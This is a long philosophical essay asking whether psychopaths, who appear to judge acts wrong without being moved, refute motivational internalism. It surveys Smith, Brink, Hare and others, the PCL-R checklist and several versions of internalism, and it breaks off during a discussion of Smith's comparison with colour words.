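# Do psychopaths refute motivational internalism?

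## Moral judgment, motivation and why philosophers turned to psychopaths

Motivational internalism is the view in moral philosophy that anyone who really judges an act wrong has at least some motive not to do it. Psychopaths look like a counterexample, because many of them seem able to say which acts are wrong and why, yet they commit those acts with no sign of reluctance or guilt. Since the late 1990s, philosophers have drawn heavily on clinical research to find out whether the counterexample is genuine.

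Suppose a man says that robbing a pensioner is wrong. When a friend asks why, he gives the usual reasons: she has done him no harm, needs the money, and would be afraid to leave the house afterwards. Later that day he robs one. He shows no sign of reluctance and regrets nothing except, perhaps, getting caught. Did he judge that the robbery was wrong, or did he only know what to say?

A *moral judgment*, in this debate, is the state of mind a person expresses by sincerely saying that an act is morally right, wrong or required. Connie Rosati, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), mentions an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells a judge that he did "wrong". He is not speaking sincerely, so he need not be making a moral judgment. *Moral motivation* means being moved, to any degree, to act as one's moral judgment says, even if other motives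 win. In an example from Joshua May's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012), someone believes he should drive a friend to the airport and has some motive to help, but ends up lying about a prior commitment.

*Motivational internalism*, or internalism for short, is the view that moral judgment necessarily comes with some moral motivation. *Motivational externalism* is the view that the link is contingent, so a person could make a moral judgment without having any motivation to act on it. Externalists do not think that such people are common. David Brink, an externalist, suggests that if sympathy is as deep a part of human nature as Hume thought, most people will want to do what they think morality demands, and moral motivation will be "widespread and predictable" without being necessary.

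So bad conduct alone doesn't refute internalism. The robber may have had a faint motive to leave the woman alone, and his greed may have been stronger. Internalism allows no exceptions, but it requires only the slightest motive. David Faraci and Tristram McPherson, in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* (2017), point out that internalists can therefore answer apparent counterexamples by saying that the motive exists but is too weak for even the agent to notice. The robber threatens internalism only if he had no such motive at all, and we can't tell that from the robbery alone.

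### Why believe in a necessary link?

Internalists usually begin from what people expect of one another. In an example that Michael Smith made famous in *The Moral Problem* (1994), two friends are waiting for a charity collector to knock, and one persuades the other that he ought to give to famine relief. If the other then refuses to give, his friend will want an explanation, such as a change of mind or weakness of will. Danielle Bromwich (2013), in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, imagines a man who agrees just before the polls close that he morally ought to vote, then announces that he is going to bed because he cannot see how that gives him any motive. His friends would be baffled and might well doubt that he meant what he said. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, expect the same doubt when someone affirms a moral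 judgment but shows no sign of a matching motive.

These cases support a close link between moral judgment and motivation, but not obviously a necessary one. An externalist can say that people expect the motive because it nearly always accompanies the judgment. Faraci and McPherson add that the examples bear most directly on what people tacitly believe about moral judgments, and that those beliefs could be wrong.

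Smith also argues from the way people's motives change when their moral judgments change. Rosati illustrates the argument with a woman who thinks abortion is wrong and protests outside a clinic. If an opponent convinces her that abortion is permissible, one would expect her to stop protesting, at least if she is good and strong-willed. Internalists can explain this because they hold that the new judgment brings its own motive. Externalists need another explanation, and Smith thinks the only one available is a general desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He objects that good people care directly about justice or the welfare of those they love, and that caring only about doing what is right, as such, would be "a fetish or moral vice".

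Externalists have answered that one person can have both kinds of concern. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argues that a desire to be moral may lead someone who judges that she should help a neighbour to want to help, and that this second desire can then persist without the first. David Copp suggests that good people may be disposed to want whatever they judge right, without needing a general desire to be moral. These replies seem strong enough to keep Smith's argument from being decisive. They show that externalists can explain why motives usually match moral judgments, but they leave open whether someone could ever make such a judgment with no motive at all.

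### What hangs on the answer

The dispute matters because internalism seems to conflict with two other views that many philosophers find attractive.

*Cognitivism* is the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. The *Humean view* of motivation, named after David Hume, is that beliefs motivate only in combination with a desire. Elizabeth Anscombe's example of two shopping lists shows how belief and desire might differ. A shopper fills his trolley to match his list, while a detective following him lists whatever he takes. If the shopper's list includes butter but the trolley doesn't, he should change the trolley. If the detective's list has the same mismatch, she should change her list. Desires are like the shopper's list, and beliefs are like the detective's. On the Humean view, action requires both, such as a desire for butter and a belief about how to get it.

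It seems that these three views cannot all be true. If cognitivism is true, the judgment "I ought to give to famine relief" is a belief. If internalism is true, everyone who has this belief is to some extent moved to give. But if the Humean view is true, being moved to give takes a desire, which is a distinct state that the belief could occur without. It should then be possible to have the belief and no motive, which internalism rules out.

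Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, still regards this triad as the central organising problem of metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true. He sorts the main camps by what they give up:

- A. J. Ayer and other traditional *noncognitivists* reject cognitivism. They take a moral judgment to be an attitude more like a desire than a belief, so that the motive comes built in.
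- Philippa Foot, as a traditional externalist, rejects internalism. She can treat moral judgments as beliefs that move people who have the relevant desires.
- John McDowell rejects the Humean view. He thinks that some moral beliefs can move a person without help from a separate desire.

Not every philosopher rejects exactly one of the three claims. Russ Shafer-Landau rejects both internalism and the Humean view, holding that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but do not always do so. Smith keeps all three. He thinks they only appear to conflict, because his internalism ties judgment to motivation only in people who are practically rational.

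If even one psychopath were a genuine counterexample to internalism, the traditional argument for noncognitivism would therefore lose a premise. That argument infers from internalism and the Humean view that moral judgments are not beliefs. Philosophers who believe in moral facts and take moral judgments to be beliefs about them would no longer have to explain how a belief can guarantee a motive.

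Noncognitivism might survive, however. Faraci and McPherson compare desires to fragility. A vase packed in a box is still fragile, although the packing keeps it from breaking. If a moral judgment is a desire-like state, a condition such as depression might similarly mask its motivating force. Internalism without exceptions would then be false even though moral judgments were not ordinary beliefs.

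### The amoralist, and a clash of intuitions

Long before philosophers looked at clinical studies, they argued about an imaginary figure, the *amoralist*, who makes moral judgments but is not moved by them at all. Internalists claim that such a person is impossible, so if one could exist, internalism would be false.

One way to construct the case is to describe someone who has lost motivation. Michael Stocker, in *Desiring the Bad* (1979), drew attention to people in deep depression or despair, who may still see what would be good to do but have no desire to do it. Brink's amoralist understands perfectly well what morality requires and is neither tired nor sad, but asks why he should care. Brink thought this was a fair question, and objected that internalists don't take the amoralist seriously enough, because they have to say that he has not really made a moral judgment.

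Internalists were not persuaded. In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, James Lenman (1999) first clarified what Brink's amoralist must be like. Someone who thinks swearing is wrong may swear all day and still try to break the habit, tell others not to swear, or bring up his children not to. Internalists can explain such a person as inconsistent or hypocritical. Brink needs someone whose moral judgment produces none of these efforts. Lenman then objected that calling this amoralist conceivable begs the question, because he is conceivable only if externalism is true.

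He added a story about a planet called Amorality, whose scientists skilfully detect and record moral facts but never let them affect what anyone wants or does. Lenman finds the story preposterous and thinks externalists cannot explain why it is. It does seem absurd to call what these scientists study "goodness", but the absurdity is clearest with a whole planet of amoralists. As Lenman concedes, it is easier to imagine a single amoralist who lives among people who do care and learns the moral vocabulary from them, which is roughly the position of a psychopath. He replies that externalists must then explain why the lone amoralist is possible when the planet is not.

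Bromwich attributes the disagreement to different ideas of understanding. Externalists point out that the amoralist applies "wrong" to the same acts as everyone else, and conclude that he understands the word. Internalists can agree that he applies it to the right acts but deny that this is enough for understanding. Neither side can persuade the other by describing the amoralist in more detail, because each interprets the details in its own way. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2015), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, observe that the crucial cases "often yield conflicting intuitions".

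Finding a real amoralist would show that amoralists are possible, so philosophers would no longer have to rely on intuitions about whether such people could exist. Psychopaths were the obvious candidates. Heidi Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, calls them "ideal candidates for testing the empirical plausibility of moral theories", since they feel no guilt, remorse or empathy and appear to be perfectly rational, though she goes on to dispute that appearance. But everyone can agree that the robber exists and still disagree about his state of mind, and Lenman thought that internalists already had an adequate description of people like him. Still, researchers can interview, test and scan a real person, which they cannot do with Brink's imaginary amoralist.

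### Who psychopaths are

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, little empathy or remorse, manipulation and antisocial conduct. The classic description is in *The Mask of Sanity*, first published in 1941 by the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. His patients were charming, often intelligent, and free of delusions and nervousness. They were also unreliable and untruthful, felt no remorse or shame, could not love anyone, and threw away their prospects for no good reason. Philosophers took an interest because such people could apparently reason well but lacked a working conscience.

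Most recent research identifies psychopaths using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a rating scale devised by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. (R. M. Hare, the British moral philosopher who also figures in this debate, is a different person.) A trained rater scores the person on twenty items, giving 0 if the trait is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is fully present, so the maximum is 40. *Psychopathy* (Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan, 2018) lists eighteen of the items in four groups and the other two separately.

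| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; manipulativeness |
| Affective | Lack of remorse or guilt; shallow affect; callousness or lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
| Lifestyle | Need for stimulation; parasitic lifestyle; lack of realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility |
| Antisocial | Poor behavioural controls; early behavioural problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility |
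| In no group | Promiscuous sexual behaviour; many short-term marital relationships |

Researchers in North America usually count a person as a psychopath at 30 points, and those in many European countries at 25. Jurjako and colleagues rightly call the cut-off "pragmatic". Scores form a continuum, with no gap at 30 between psychopaths and everyone else. An offender with 27 points could count as a psychopath in one country's research and be part of the comparison group in another's.

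People with the same high total can also differ greatly. The four affective items are worth 8 points, so someone could score zero on all four, with normal remorse and empathy, and still reach 32. Such a person would be very unusual, but the possibility is a reason not to treat "psychopath" as another word for "person without moral feeling". None of the twenty items concerns whether the person judges anything to be wrong, so researchers can use the checklist to find people worth asking about morality, but not to settle whether their answers express moral judgments.

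### The argument from psychopathy

With both halves in place, the philosophical theory and the clinical picture, the argument is short:

1. Psychopaths make moral judgments. At least some of them sincerely judge that certain acts, such as robbing a pensioner, are wrong.
2. They are not moved by these judgments at all.
3. If internalism is true, nobody can make a moral judgment and not be moved by it at all.

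Therefore internalism is false.

The argument is valid, and one psychopath with one such judgment would be enough, so it doesn't matter that psychopaths are rare or that some have moral motives on other occasions. But the same person has to satisfy both (1) and (2) with respect to the same judgment, and (2) has to be true as stated. A lack of remorse, which the PCL-R does measure, is weaker evidence than it seems, because remorse comes after the act and the motive in question would have come before it.

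Externalists who use the argument accept all three premises. Some of their opponents deny (1) because they think psychopaths use moral words only in inverted commas, to report what other people call wrong. Others deny (2) because they think psychopaths still have a faint motive. Others deny (3) because they restrict internalism to people who are practically rational, psychologically normal or virtuous.

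## The versions of internalism and what would refute each

Premise (3) is true of the strictest form of internalism, which rules out anyone who makes a moral judgment and is not moved by it at all. But many philosophers who call themselves internalists hold weaker views, some of which easily allow for a case like the robber's.

Let J mean that a person judges an act morally wrong, and M that she has at least some motive not to do it. The arrow → means "if … then", and the box □ means "necessarily", or in every possible situation, whether or not it has actually occurred.

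### Internalism without exceptions

*Unconditional internalism* is the claim that, necessarily, anyone who judges an act morally wrong is at least to some extent moved not to do it:

□(J → M)

A single possible case of J without M would refute this version. Many philosophers think that depression and exhaustion supply such cases. Eggers (2015), in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, replies that they rejected this version too early because they did not take the words "to some extent" seriously. What people do reveals only the motives that prevailed. Their reports are not much better evidence, since people may be good at telling what made them act but bad at detecting motives too weak to affect what they did. A man who says he doesn't care may mean only that he feels no urge, but philosophers count some states as motives even though they don't feel like anything.

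One could detect a very weak motive only in a situation where nothing competes with it. Eggers takes this idea from Hume, who was arguing against the view that all human motives are selfish. Hume imagined a creature with no concern for others, which would have no basis for choosing between the prosperity and the ruin of nations. Any human being, he argued, would prefer prosperity if nothing else were at stake, so even selfish people have some concern for others, although other motives may always outweigh it in real life.

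In Eggers's version, a man who thinks lying is wrong must choose, by moving a finger, between a world where people are honest and one where they often lie. He will live in neither world, and nobody will find out what he chose. He feels no compassion and has no standing desire to do what is right. Externalists seem committed to predicting that he will be indifferent. Eggers finds it more plausible that he will choose the honest world, because it seems morally better to him and he has no motive to choose the other.

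Externalists could accept the prediction. If it sounds odd, that may be because it is hard to imagine a man with moral opinions who has no compassion and no wish to do right. Still, the example shows that a psychopath who sincerely judges lying wrong but lacks even a tie-breaking preference for honesty would refute unconditional internalism. The example also tests a slightly wider claim, on which the motive may be to stop other people from doing wrong. A robber who would rather others left pensioners alone would satisfy that claim, even if he had no motive to leave them alone himself.

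Eggers doubts that any experiment could produce the refutation. Researchers would have to remove every competing motive, including boredom, mischief and the wish to impress the researchers. He argues that bodily measurements would have the same problem, because researchers can learn which signals go with motivation only by seeing which ones go with action, and action reveals only the motives that weren't outweighed. This seems too pessimistic. A motive that is outweighed in one situation may lead to action in another, so researchers could learn what signal it gives when it leads to action and then look for that signal when it is outweighed. Still, failing to find a faint signal would not prove there was no motive.

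Bromwich also defends the unrestricted claim, but by attacking the externalist idea that anyone who applies "wrong" to the right acts understands the word. She uses an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man she calls Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse if anyone sat on them. He applies the word correctly, but Bromwich says he does not understand what a sofa is.

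The example shows that correct application is not enough for understanding, but not that a psychopath lacks understanding. Albert denies something that everyone else knows about sofas, whereas the robber may agree with everything his neighbours say about robbery. Bromwich accepts this difference. She wants only to block the inference from correct use to understanding.

Bromwich also answers Svavarsdóttir's argument about the burden of proof. Svavarsdóttir describes a man named Patrick, who agrees that he is morally obliged to help a persecuted stranger and could do so with almost no sacrifice, but says he can't be bothered. One possible explanation is that he sincerely judges that he is obliged but is unmoved. Internalists have to rule out that explanation whatever else they learn about him, so Svavarsdóttir thinks they must justify doing so. Bromwich responds with Patrick's twin sister,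 Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help and then helps. Externalists likewise have to rule out the explanation that her judgment necessarily moved her.

However, the two cases are not quite parallel. Internalists must reject Svavarsdóttir's account of what happened in Patrick's mind, but externalists such as Shafer-Landau can accept everything internalists say happened in Patricia's, including that her judgment moved her without help from any other desire. They deny only that it had to move her. So Svavarsdóttir's argument still has some force, though it does not show that Patrick is possible.

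### Internalism with conditions

*Conditional internalism* is the claim that, necessarily, anyone who judges an act morally wrong and meets a further condition, C, is at least to some extent moved not to do it:

□((J and C) → M)

Its defenders disagree about C. Smith's condition is practical rationality. On his view, to judge an act right is roughly to believe that one would want to do it if one were fully rational. A person who believes this but has no desire to do the act is inconsistent, rather like someone who thinks all the evidence shows that her train has gone but still believes it is coming.

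The claim would be empty if "rational" just meant "moved by one's moral judgments". Faraci and McPherson avoid this by using "rational" to mean that a person's attitudes are coherent. Someone who believes both that the bank is open and that it is shut is irrational in this sense, whatever he thinks about morality.

Smith's argument from changes of moral judgment, including his charge that externalism makes moral motivation a fetish, supports at most a conditional version of internalism, because it concerns only good and strong-willed people. It leaves open whether a bad person could judge robbery wrong and feel no motivation to refrain from it.

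It is also unclear whether externalists need to appeal to what Smith calls a fetish. Besides the replies from Svavarsdóttir and Copp, they can appeal to what Faraci and McPherson call a patchwork of ordinary motives, such as kindness, respect, concern for particular people and the wish to be able to justify oneself. This could explain why motivation changes along with judgment. If Rosati's protester wants to protect the unborn, an argument that changes her mind about whether abortion harms anyone will also change what her concern leads her to do. These motives explain less when she changes her mind only because someone she trusts tells her that she is wrong. But in that case a desire to do the right thing, whatever it is, seems sensible, not a fetish. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco 2025) also challenges Smith's view that such a desire is a moral defect.

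Other internalists make psychological normality the condition. They can say that a depressed person's moral judgments still tend to move her but that her illness blocks the effect. "Normal" here means that deliberation and motivation are working as they should, not that the person is like most people. It is difficult to explain what "working as they should" means without including in the definition that moral judgments motivate.

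McDowell and others think that a virtuous person sees what a situation requires in a way that moves her, and that someone who remains unmoved has not fully seen it. Externalists would reject that explanation, but they could still accept that virtuous people are moved by their moral judgments, since this is part of being virtuous.

Bromwich objects that once internalists add a condition, their view becomes very hard to distinguish from externalism, because both then allow moral judgment without motivation. Smith's version still differs from externalism. When Brink's amoralist asks why he should care, an externalist can regard him as perfectly rational, but Smith has to say that the amoralist is failing by his own standards.

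### Internalism about histories and communities

Some internalists allow a moral judgment to come without a motive, as long as it has the right connection to judgments that do motivate. Björklund and colleagues compare two people who say that a life of service is good. One used to live by this but no longer cares about anyone except herself, and the other has never cared about anyone. It is easier to believe that the first still holds the opinion, since she seems to have lost her motivation without changing her mind. This suggests that a connection to the person's own earlier, motivating judgments might be enough.

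*Communal internalism* looks to other people instead. It is the claim that, necessarily, if someone makes a moral judgment, people in her community are generally moved by judgments of that kind. If G stands for this fact about the community, the formula is:

□(J → G)

*Metaethical Internalism* (Tresan 2008) compares moral judgments to money. A banknote that a shopkeeper frames and never spends is still money, because people use notes like it to pay for things, but there could be no money if nobody had ever used any. Similarly, there could be amoralists as long as other people cared about doing what they judged right. Simon Blackburn, a noncognitivist, similarly concedes that "externalists can have individual cases, but internalism wins the war".

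James Dreier combines the two ideas, holding that an unmoved person can still make moral judgments if she was moved in the past, or if her judgments belong to a practice in which such judgments often move people. To show that some link between moral judgment and motivation is needed, he imagines a community of "Sadists" who have a word that they apply to helping, honesty and keeping faith, just as English speakers apply "right", but who are repelled by whatever they apply it to. It seems wrong to translate their word as "right". As Tresan notes, though, this shows only that people who judge something right cannot simply be repelled by it. A community that felt nothing either way would be a better test.

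Faraci and McPherson doubt that intuitions about such communities are good evidence. People talk about what they ought to do partly because they care about things like cooperation and prudence, so one would have to imagine a society that cared about none of these, somehow developed a vocabulary for them anyway, and still functioned. They also describe a woman, Sally, who plans her life by what she "ought" to do in a community where nobody else is ever moved by such thoughts. If making these judgments requires belonging to a community that is generally moved by them, Sally makes none, which is hard to believe.

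### What the necessity applies to

Tresan distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse:

- Necessarily, parents have children.
- Parents necessarily have children.

"Necessarily, parents have children" is true, because nobody counts as a parent without a child, but "parents necessarily have children" is false, because your own parents could have remained childless. They would have been the same two people, and the description "parents" would not have applied to them.

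Internalism could be true in the same way. Perhaps a belief counts as a moral judgment only if the right motive accompanies it, although the belief could exist without the motive. Moral judgments would then be like inspiring beliefs. A belief that inspires no one is not an inspiring belief, but the same belief might inspire someone tomorrow.

If so, internalism no longer conflicts with the views that moral judgments are beliefs and that beliefs motivate only with the help of a desire. Tresan argues that the usual evidence for internalism, people's reluctance to say that amoralists make moral judgments, supports only this modest reading. Noncognitivists need the stronger claim that the state itself could not exist without the motive.

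Blackburn pointed out that Tresan's proposal has the odd consequence that a belief that is now a moral belief might not have been one. Tresan replies that the same is true of cars, since the object in your driveway would not have been a car if it had come together by chance in a world without minds. That seems right, but it is harder to accept that two people could have beliefs with exactly the same content while only one of them believes that robbery is wrong.

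Philosophers also disagree about how anyone could know that the link is necessary. Most internalists have treated their claim as one about concepts, like the claim that bachelors are unmarried, which anyone who understands the word "bachelor" can work out. Others treat it as a claim about what moral judgment turns out to be, like the discovery that gold is an element. People used gold for thousands of years before chemists established this. They could easily imagine that gold was a mixture, but it did not follow that it could have been one.

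If internalism is like the claim about gold, imagining an amoralist proves nothing. Eggers argues that even if internalism is a claim about concepts, an imagined amoralist may not be decisive, because the concept of moral judgment is far more complicated than that of a bachelor and people can overlook what it implies.

A real case could threaten either kind of claim. Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, gives the example of pain. Some philosophers thought that pain was unpleasant by definition, until they learned of pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people with damage to the brain's posterior insula report pain but are completely indifferent to it. Milevski thinks this refutes the definition. Someone could still keep the definition by saying that what these patients feel is not pain, just as an internalist can say that what psychopaths express is not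 a moral judgment.

### One psychopath against every version

Milevski, who defends unconditional internalism, says a counterexample to it would need a single person who understands moral concepts, sincerely makes a moral judgment and has no motive at all to act on it. If the robber meets all three requirements, premises (1) and (2) are true of him.

| Version | Does he refute it? | What else would have to be true? |
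|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Yes | Nothing |
| Conditional: rational people | Not by himself | He is practically rational |
| Conditional: normal people | Not by himself | His psychology is normal in the relevant sense |
| Conditional: virtuous people | No | He is virtuous, which his indifference rules out |
| Own past motivation required | Not by himself | None of his relevant earlier moral judgments moved him either |
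| Dreier's mixed view | Not by himself | He was never moved, and his judgments have no link to a practice in which such judgments often move people |
| Communal | No | People in his community are not generally moved by such judgments |

Of the conditional views, psychopaths are most likely to threaten Smith's, and philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are practically rational. Their irrationality would help Smith only if the missing motive were itself a failure of rationality, or at least resulted from one. The robber might be hopeless at planning his finances, but that would not explain why his judgment about the pensioner doesn't motivate him.

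A psychopath is a poor counterexample to the view about normal people, because he has a personality disorder. An ordinary meat-eater might be a better one. Faraci and McPherson write that vegan philosophers often meet people who say they are convinced that they ought to be vegan but are not motivated to do it. If some of these people are sincere and have no motive at all, normal people can be unmoved by a moral judgment too. Internalists can reply that the motive is there but very weak.

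If internalism requires only that the person once cared, a psychopath who had never cared would be a counterexample, but an adult who lost his moral motivation through brain damage would not. Communal internalism is much harder to refute. Even a large group of psychopaths in a prison would not refute it, because they would have learned their moral words from people who did care. Refuting it would take a whole community whose members made moral judgments but were not generally moved by them, and clinical studies will not find one.

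The psychopathic robber could undermine the traditional argument for noncognitivism without refuting internalism. Suppose he has exactly the same belief about robbery as his neighbour, but only the neighbour is moved by it. Tresan's distinction would allow internalists to say that the belief counts as a moral judgment only in the neighbour. But the robber would still have the belief without the motive, and noncognitivists have to deny that this is possible.

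## The reply that psychopaths use moral words only in inverted commas

Defenders of unconditional internalism have to say either that the robber has some faint motive or that he never judged the robbery wrong. The best-known way to deny the judgment comes from R. M. Hare, who argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that people can use words like "good" and "ought" without evaluating anything. An atheist guiding visitors round a cathedral might call a bone in a glass case the most sacred object in the building. She means only that believers treat it as sacred, and in a guidebook she might put the word in inverted commas. When the robber says that robbing pensioners is wrong, perhaps he too means only that other people consider it wrong.

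### Why Hare needed the inverted commas

In Hare's example about manners, "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos" may mean only that people of a certain kind have a standard that requires the visit. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic Fact and representation*, quotes Hare's account of how this happens. Someone whose standards have become very stable treats "ought" more and more as a description, until the standard is "ossified" and the word no longer expresses any evaluation. Hare distinguished this from lip service, in which a speaker praises something just because everyone else does.

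He needed such a use because of his theory of what moral words are for. Two people can agree exactly on how a wine tastes and still disagree about whether it is good. Hare concluded that someone who calls a wine good is doing more than describing its taste, because she is also commending it. He thought that moral words likewise both describe and guide, and that guiding choices is their main job. His argument about someone like the robber would go roughly as follows:

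1. Anyone who judges, in the full sense, that he ought not to rob people accepts the instruction "Don't rob people."
2. Anyone who sincerely accepts an instruction is disposed to follow it when he can.
3. The robber has no such disposition.

Therefore he does not judge, in the full sense, that he ought not to rob people.

Since the psychopath still says the right words and doesn't seem confused, he must be using them in some other way, and the inverted-commas use explains how. Hare's second step is that someone who assents to an instruction but doesn't follow it, though he could, is insincere. This is stronger than internalism requires. An internalist can claim instead that accepting an instruction brings at least a slight inclination to follow it.

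Externalists can reject the first step. Rønnow-Rasmussen observes that Hare's argument seems to beg the question. Hare says that the evaluative "ought" entails an imperative "by definition", but his opponents deny that moral judgments have to guide anyone. The wine example also doesn't prove that commending is a separate part of the meaning of "good". Rønnow-Rasmussen suggests that "good wine" might mean something like "wine that I want", which describes the speaker. Two people could then agree about the taste and disagree about whether the wine is good *for them*.

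Still, internalists may not need to prove Hare's theory. Lenman points out that if externalists offer real psychopaths as evidence, they are claiming to have the best explanation of how these people talk and behave. If the rival inverted-commas account explains this equally well, psychopaths give us no reason to prefer externalism.

Hare's story about ossified standards doesn't fit psychopaths very well. It describes someone whose values have hardened into habit, whereas a psychopath may never have had the values. He would have had to pick up the inverted-commas use directly from other people, which is possible only because those people use the words in the ordinary way. Lenman shows why with a regress. If everyone meant by "good" only "what other people consider good", they would all mean "what others consider that others consider good", and so on, and nobody would ever have said anything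 about what was good.

### Reporting, mimicking and deferring

The phrase "in inverted commas" can cover at least three different claims about a psychopath:

- **Reporting:** he knows what standards other people have and says, truly and sincerely, that robbery violates them.
- **Mimicry:** he has learned which moral sentences people approve of but doesn't grasp what they mean, like someone reciting a prayer in a language he doesn't know.
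- **Deference:** he intends "wrong" to mean whatever other people mean by it and relies on them to know what it applies to, as someone blind from birth might say that grass is green.

Hare's example of the So-and-sos is a case of reporting. But Rønnow-Rasmussen also quotes a later book, *Moral Thinking*, in which Hare says that a person who thinks an act's wrongness is no reason to avoid it has not fully grasped the word "wrong". That claim is about understanding, and a reporter could fully understand "wrong" but choose not to use it to express his own view, just as the cathedral guide understands "sacred".

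Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, writes that psychopaths' moral talk is "in effect, in inverted commas", and explains that they use it to manipulate people or to appear to conform. But a man who lies to a parole board about thinking his crime was wrong probably understands what he is claiming to think. If so, he has the concept of wrongness and is pretending to hold an opinion, not mimicking moral talk.

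Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, groups reporting, mimicry and deference as "deferential" judgments, in contrast to judgments that express the speaker's own view of what there is reason to do. He argues that psychopaths' judgments are deferential. Their moral verdicts differ only slightly from other people's, yet in their own decisions they give no weight to anyone's welfare, or even to "the rules" they like to cite. If their verdicts expressed their own outlook, one would expect them to differ much more.

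This is a good argument if people base their moral verdicts on the same considerations that they weigh when deciding what to do. Externalists can deny that people always do this. The robber may sincerely think that the pensioner's fear makes robbing her wrong, yet give no weight to her fear or to the wrongness when he decides how to get money.

It also isn't clear that deferring to others stops someone from making a judgment. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech but can still believe there is an elm in the park because a gardener told them. Burge, whose story about sofas Bromwich uses, describes a network of deference in which ordinary speakers rely on those who can best explain what a word applies to. If "wrong" works like "elm", a psychopath who defers has judged that robbery is wrong, and premise (1) of the argument from psychopathy is true. Internalists therefore need "wrong" to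 be a word that nobody can fully understand by deferring to others.

### Four questions for an inmate

Suppose the robber is now in prison and tells an interviewer, "The robbery was wrong." She asks him four more questions, and he has no reason to lie.

| Question | If he is reporting | If he is mimicking | If he is deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you think it was wrong yourself, or do you mean that other people do? | He says that other people do. | He says that he does, because he has learned to say so, but can't explain the difference. | He says that he does, meaning by "wrong" what everyone else means. |
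| Would it have been wrong if everyone had approved of robbing pensioners? | He says no, unless he means "by the standards people have now". | He has no settled answer, and may change it if she rewords the question. | He says yes, if he has noticed that people don't think approval would make it right. |
| What if you had tricked her out of the money and she had never noticed? | He says that this is wrong too, if he knows people's standards well. | He falls back on a stock phrase, which may not fit. | He says that it is probably wrong, and accepts correction if others disagree. |
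| Your cellmate says there was nothing wrong with it. Is he mistaken? | He says yes only if the cellmate is talking about what people accept. | He may agree with the cellmate and still repeat that it was wrong. | He says yes, and thinks that other people could settle the matter. |

If a psychopath tells an interviewer that he himself thinks an act was wrong, that it would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it, and that his cellmate is mistaken to disagree, he doesn't seem to be reporting anyone else's standards. If he also applies moral words sensibly to new cases, he doesn't seem to be mimicking how others use them.

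A psychopath who tells an interviewer that a robbery was wrong might still only be deferring to how other people use the word. His answers wouldn't settle this, because Brink's amoralist, who really judges the robbery wrong but doesn't care, would give much the same ones. The amoralist might be less willing to accept correction, but many people who care about morality also accept correction from those they trust. The interviewer could therefore know almost everything about how the psychopath uses the word, and philosophers could still disagree about whether he had made a moral judgment.

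The question about his own opinion is the most direct, and psychologists have since tried asking people separately about their own standards and society's. But in a real interview, an inmate who hopes for parole has an obvious reason to say that he himself condemns the robbery.

### Can an amoralist disagree with everyone else?

Brink objects to Hare that an amoralist need not be talking about what other people think. He can regard something as a real moral requirement, not just a conventional one, and still be indifferent to it. The objection is strongest when the amoralist rejects his own society's morality. A man might say that eating meat is wrong, although everyone he knows thinks it is fine, and still eat it every day without a qualm. It is hard to see whose opinion he would be reporting.

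Lenman answers with the example of another atheist, who thinks he understands Scripture better than believers do and may well be right. Similarly, the meat-eater may think his neighbours already accept a principle against causing needless suffering but haven't noticed what it implies about eating meat. He would then be making a claim about their morality without sharing it.

Lenman admits that this works only for fairly limited disagreements. If an amoralist disagreed with his society about nearly everything, nobody could take him to be interpreting its moral code. But Lenman thinks this case would be worse for externalists, because it would be hard to see what the man was talking about. He compares it to religion, where someone may himself believe that the gods are "a gang of malevolent tadpoles" but can't expect anyone to accept this as an interpretation of St Paul. A man who lived by extremely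 odd rules, and suffered for them, might have a recognisable moral outlook, but it is much less clear what someone would mean if he called the same odd things wrong and took no interest in avoiding them.

Lenman is probably right about these extremes, but there are cases in between. Suppose the meat-eater agrees with his neighbours about promises, theft and violence, but thinks they are wrong to believe that animals matter less than people. He also thinks that nothing else they believe commits them to giving up this view. He gives arguments that make sense. He isn't interpreting anyone's code, and it is clear what he is talking about. If he could do all this while entirely unmoved, his moral claims would not be reports.

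This is a stronger objection to the claim that every *possible* amoralist is only reporting other people's moral views than to the same claim about actual psychopaths. Someone who gives only conventional answers, as Finlay thinks psychopaths mostly do, may well be repeating what he has heard. But unconditional internalism rules out possible amoralists as well as actual ones, so its defenders must also account for the imaginary dissenter.

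Another objection is that psychopaths sometimes seem to mean what they say. Internalists can accept this. The cathedral guide is sincere too, because she believes what she tells visitors about the bone. A person who mimics moral talk may even sincerely think he is making a moral judgment and be wrong, just as someone may think he understands a theory when he has only memorised its slogans.

Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that psychopaths are sincere when they make moral claims, because they are manipulative and often lie. This is a good reason to distrust what a psychopath tells a judge, but a weaker reason to distrust everything psychopaths say about morality. Even a habitual liar has opinions and may state them when he has nothing to gain by lying, and a single sincere moral judgment without motivation would be enough to refute internalism.

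### Smith's comparison with colour words

Smith agrees with Hare that amoralists don't make moral judgments, but he doesn't think they must therefore be talking about what other people believe. He says that at best they "try to make moral judgements but fail" (quoted in Bromwich). A dissenting amoralist is then no special problem, since a failed attempt at a moral judgment needn't be a report of anyone else's beliefs.

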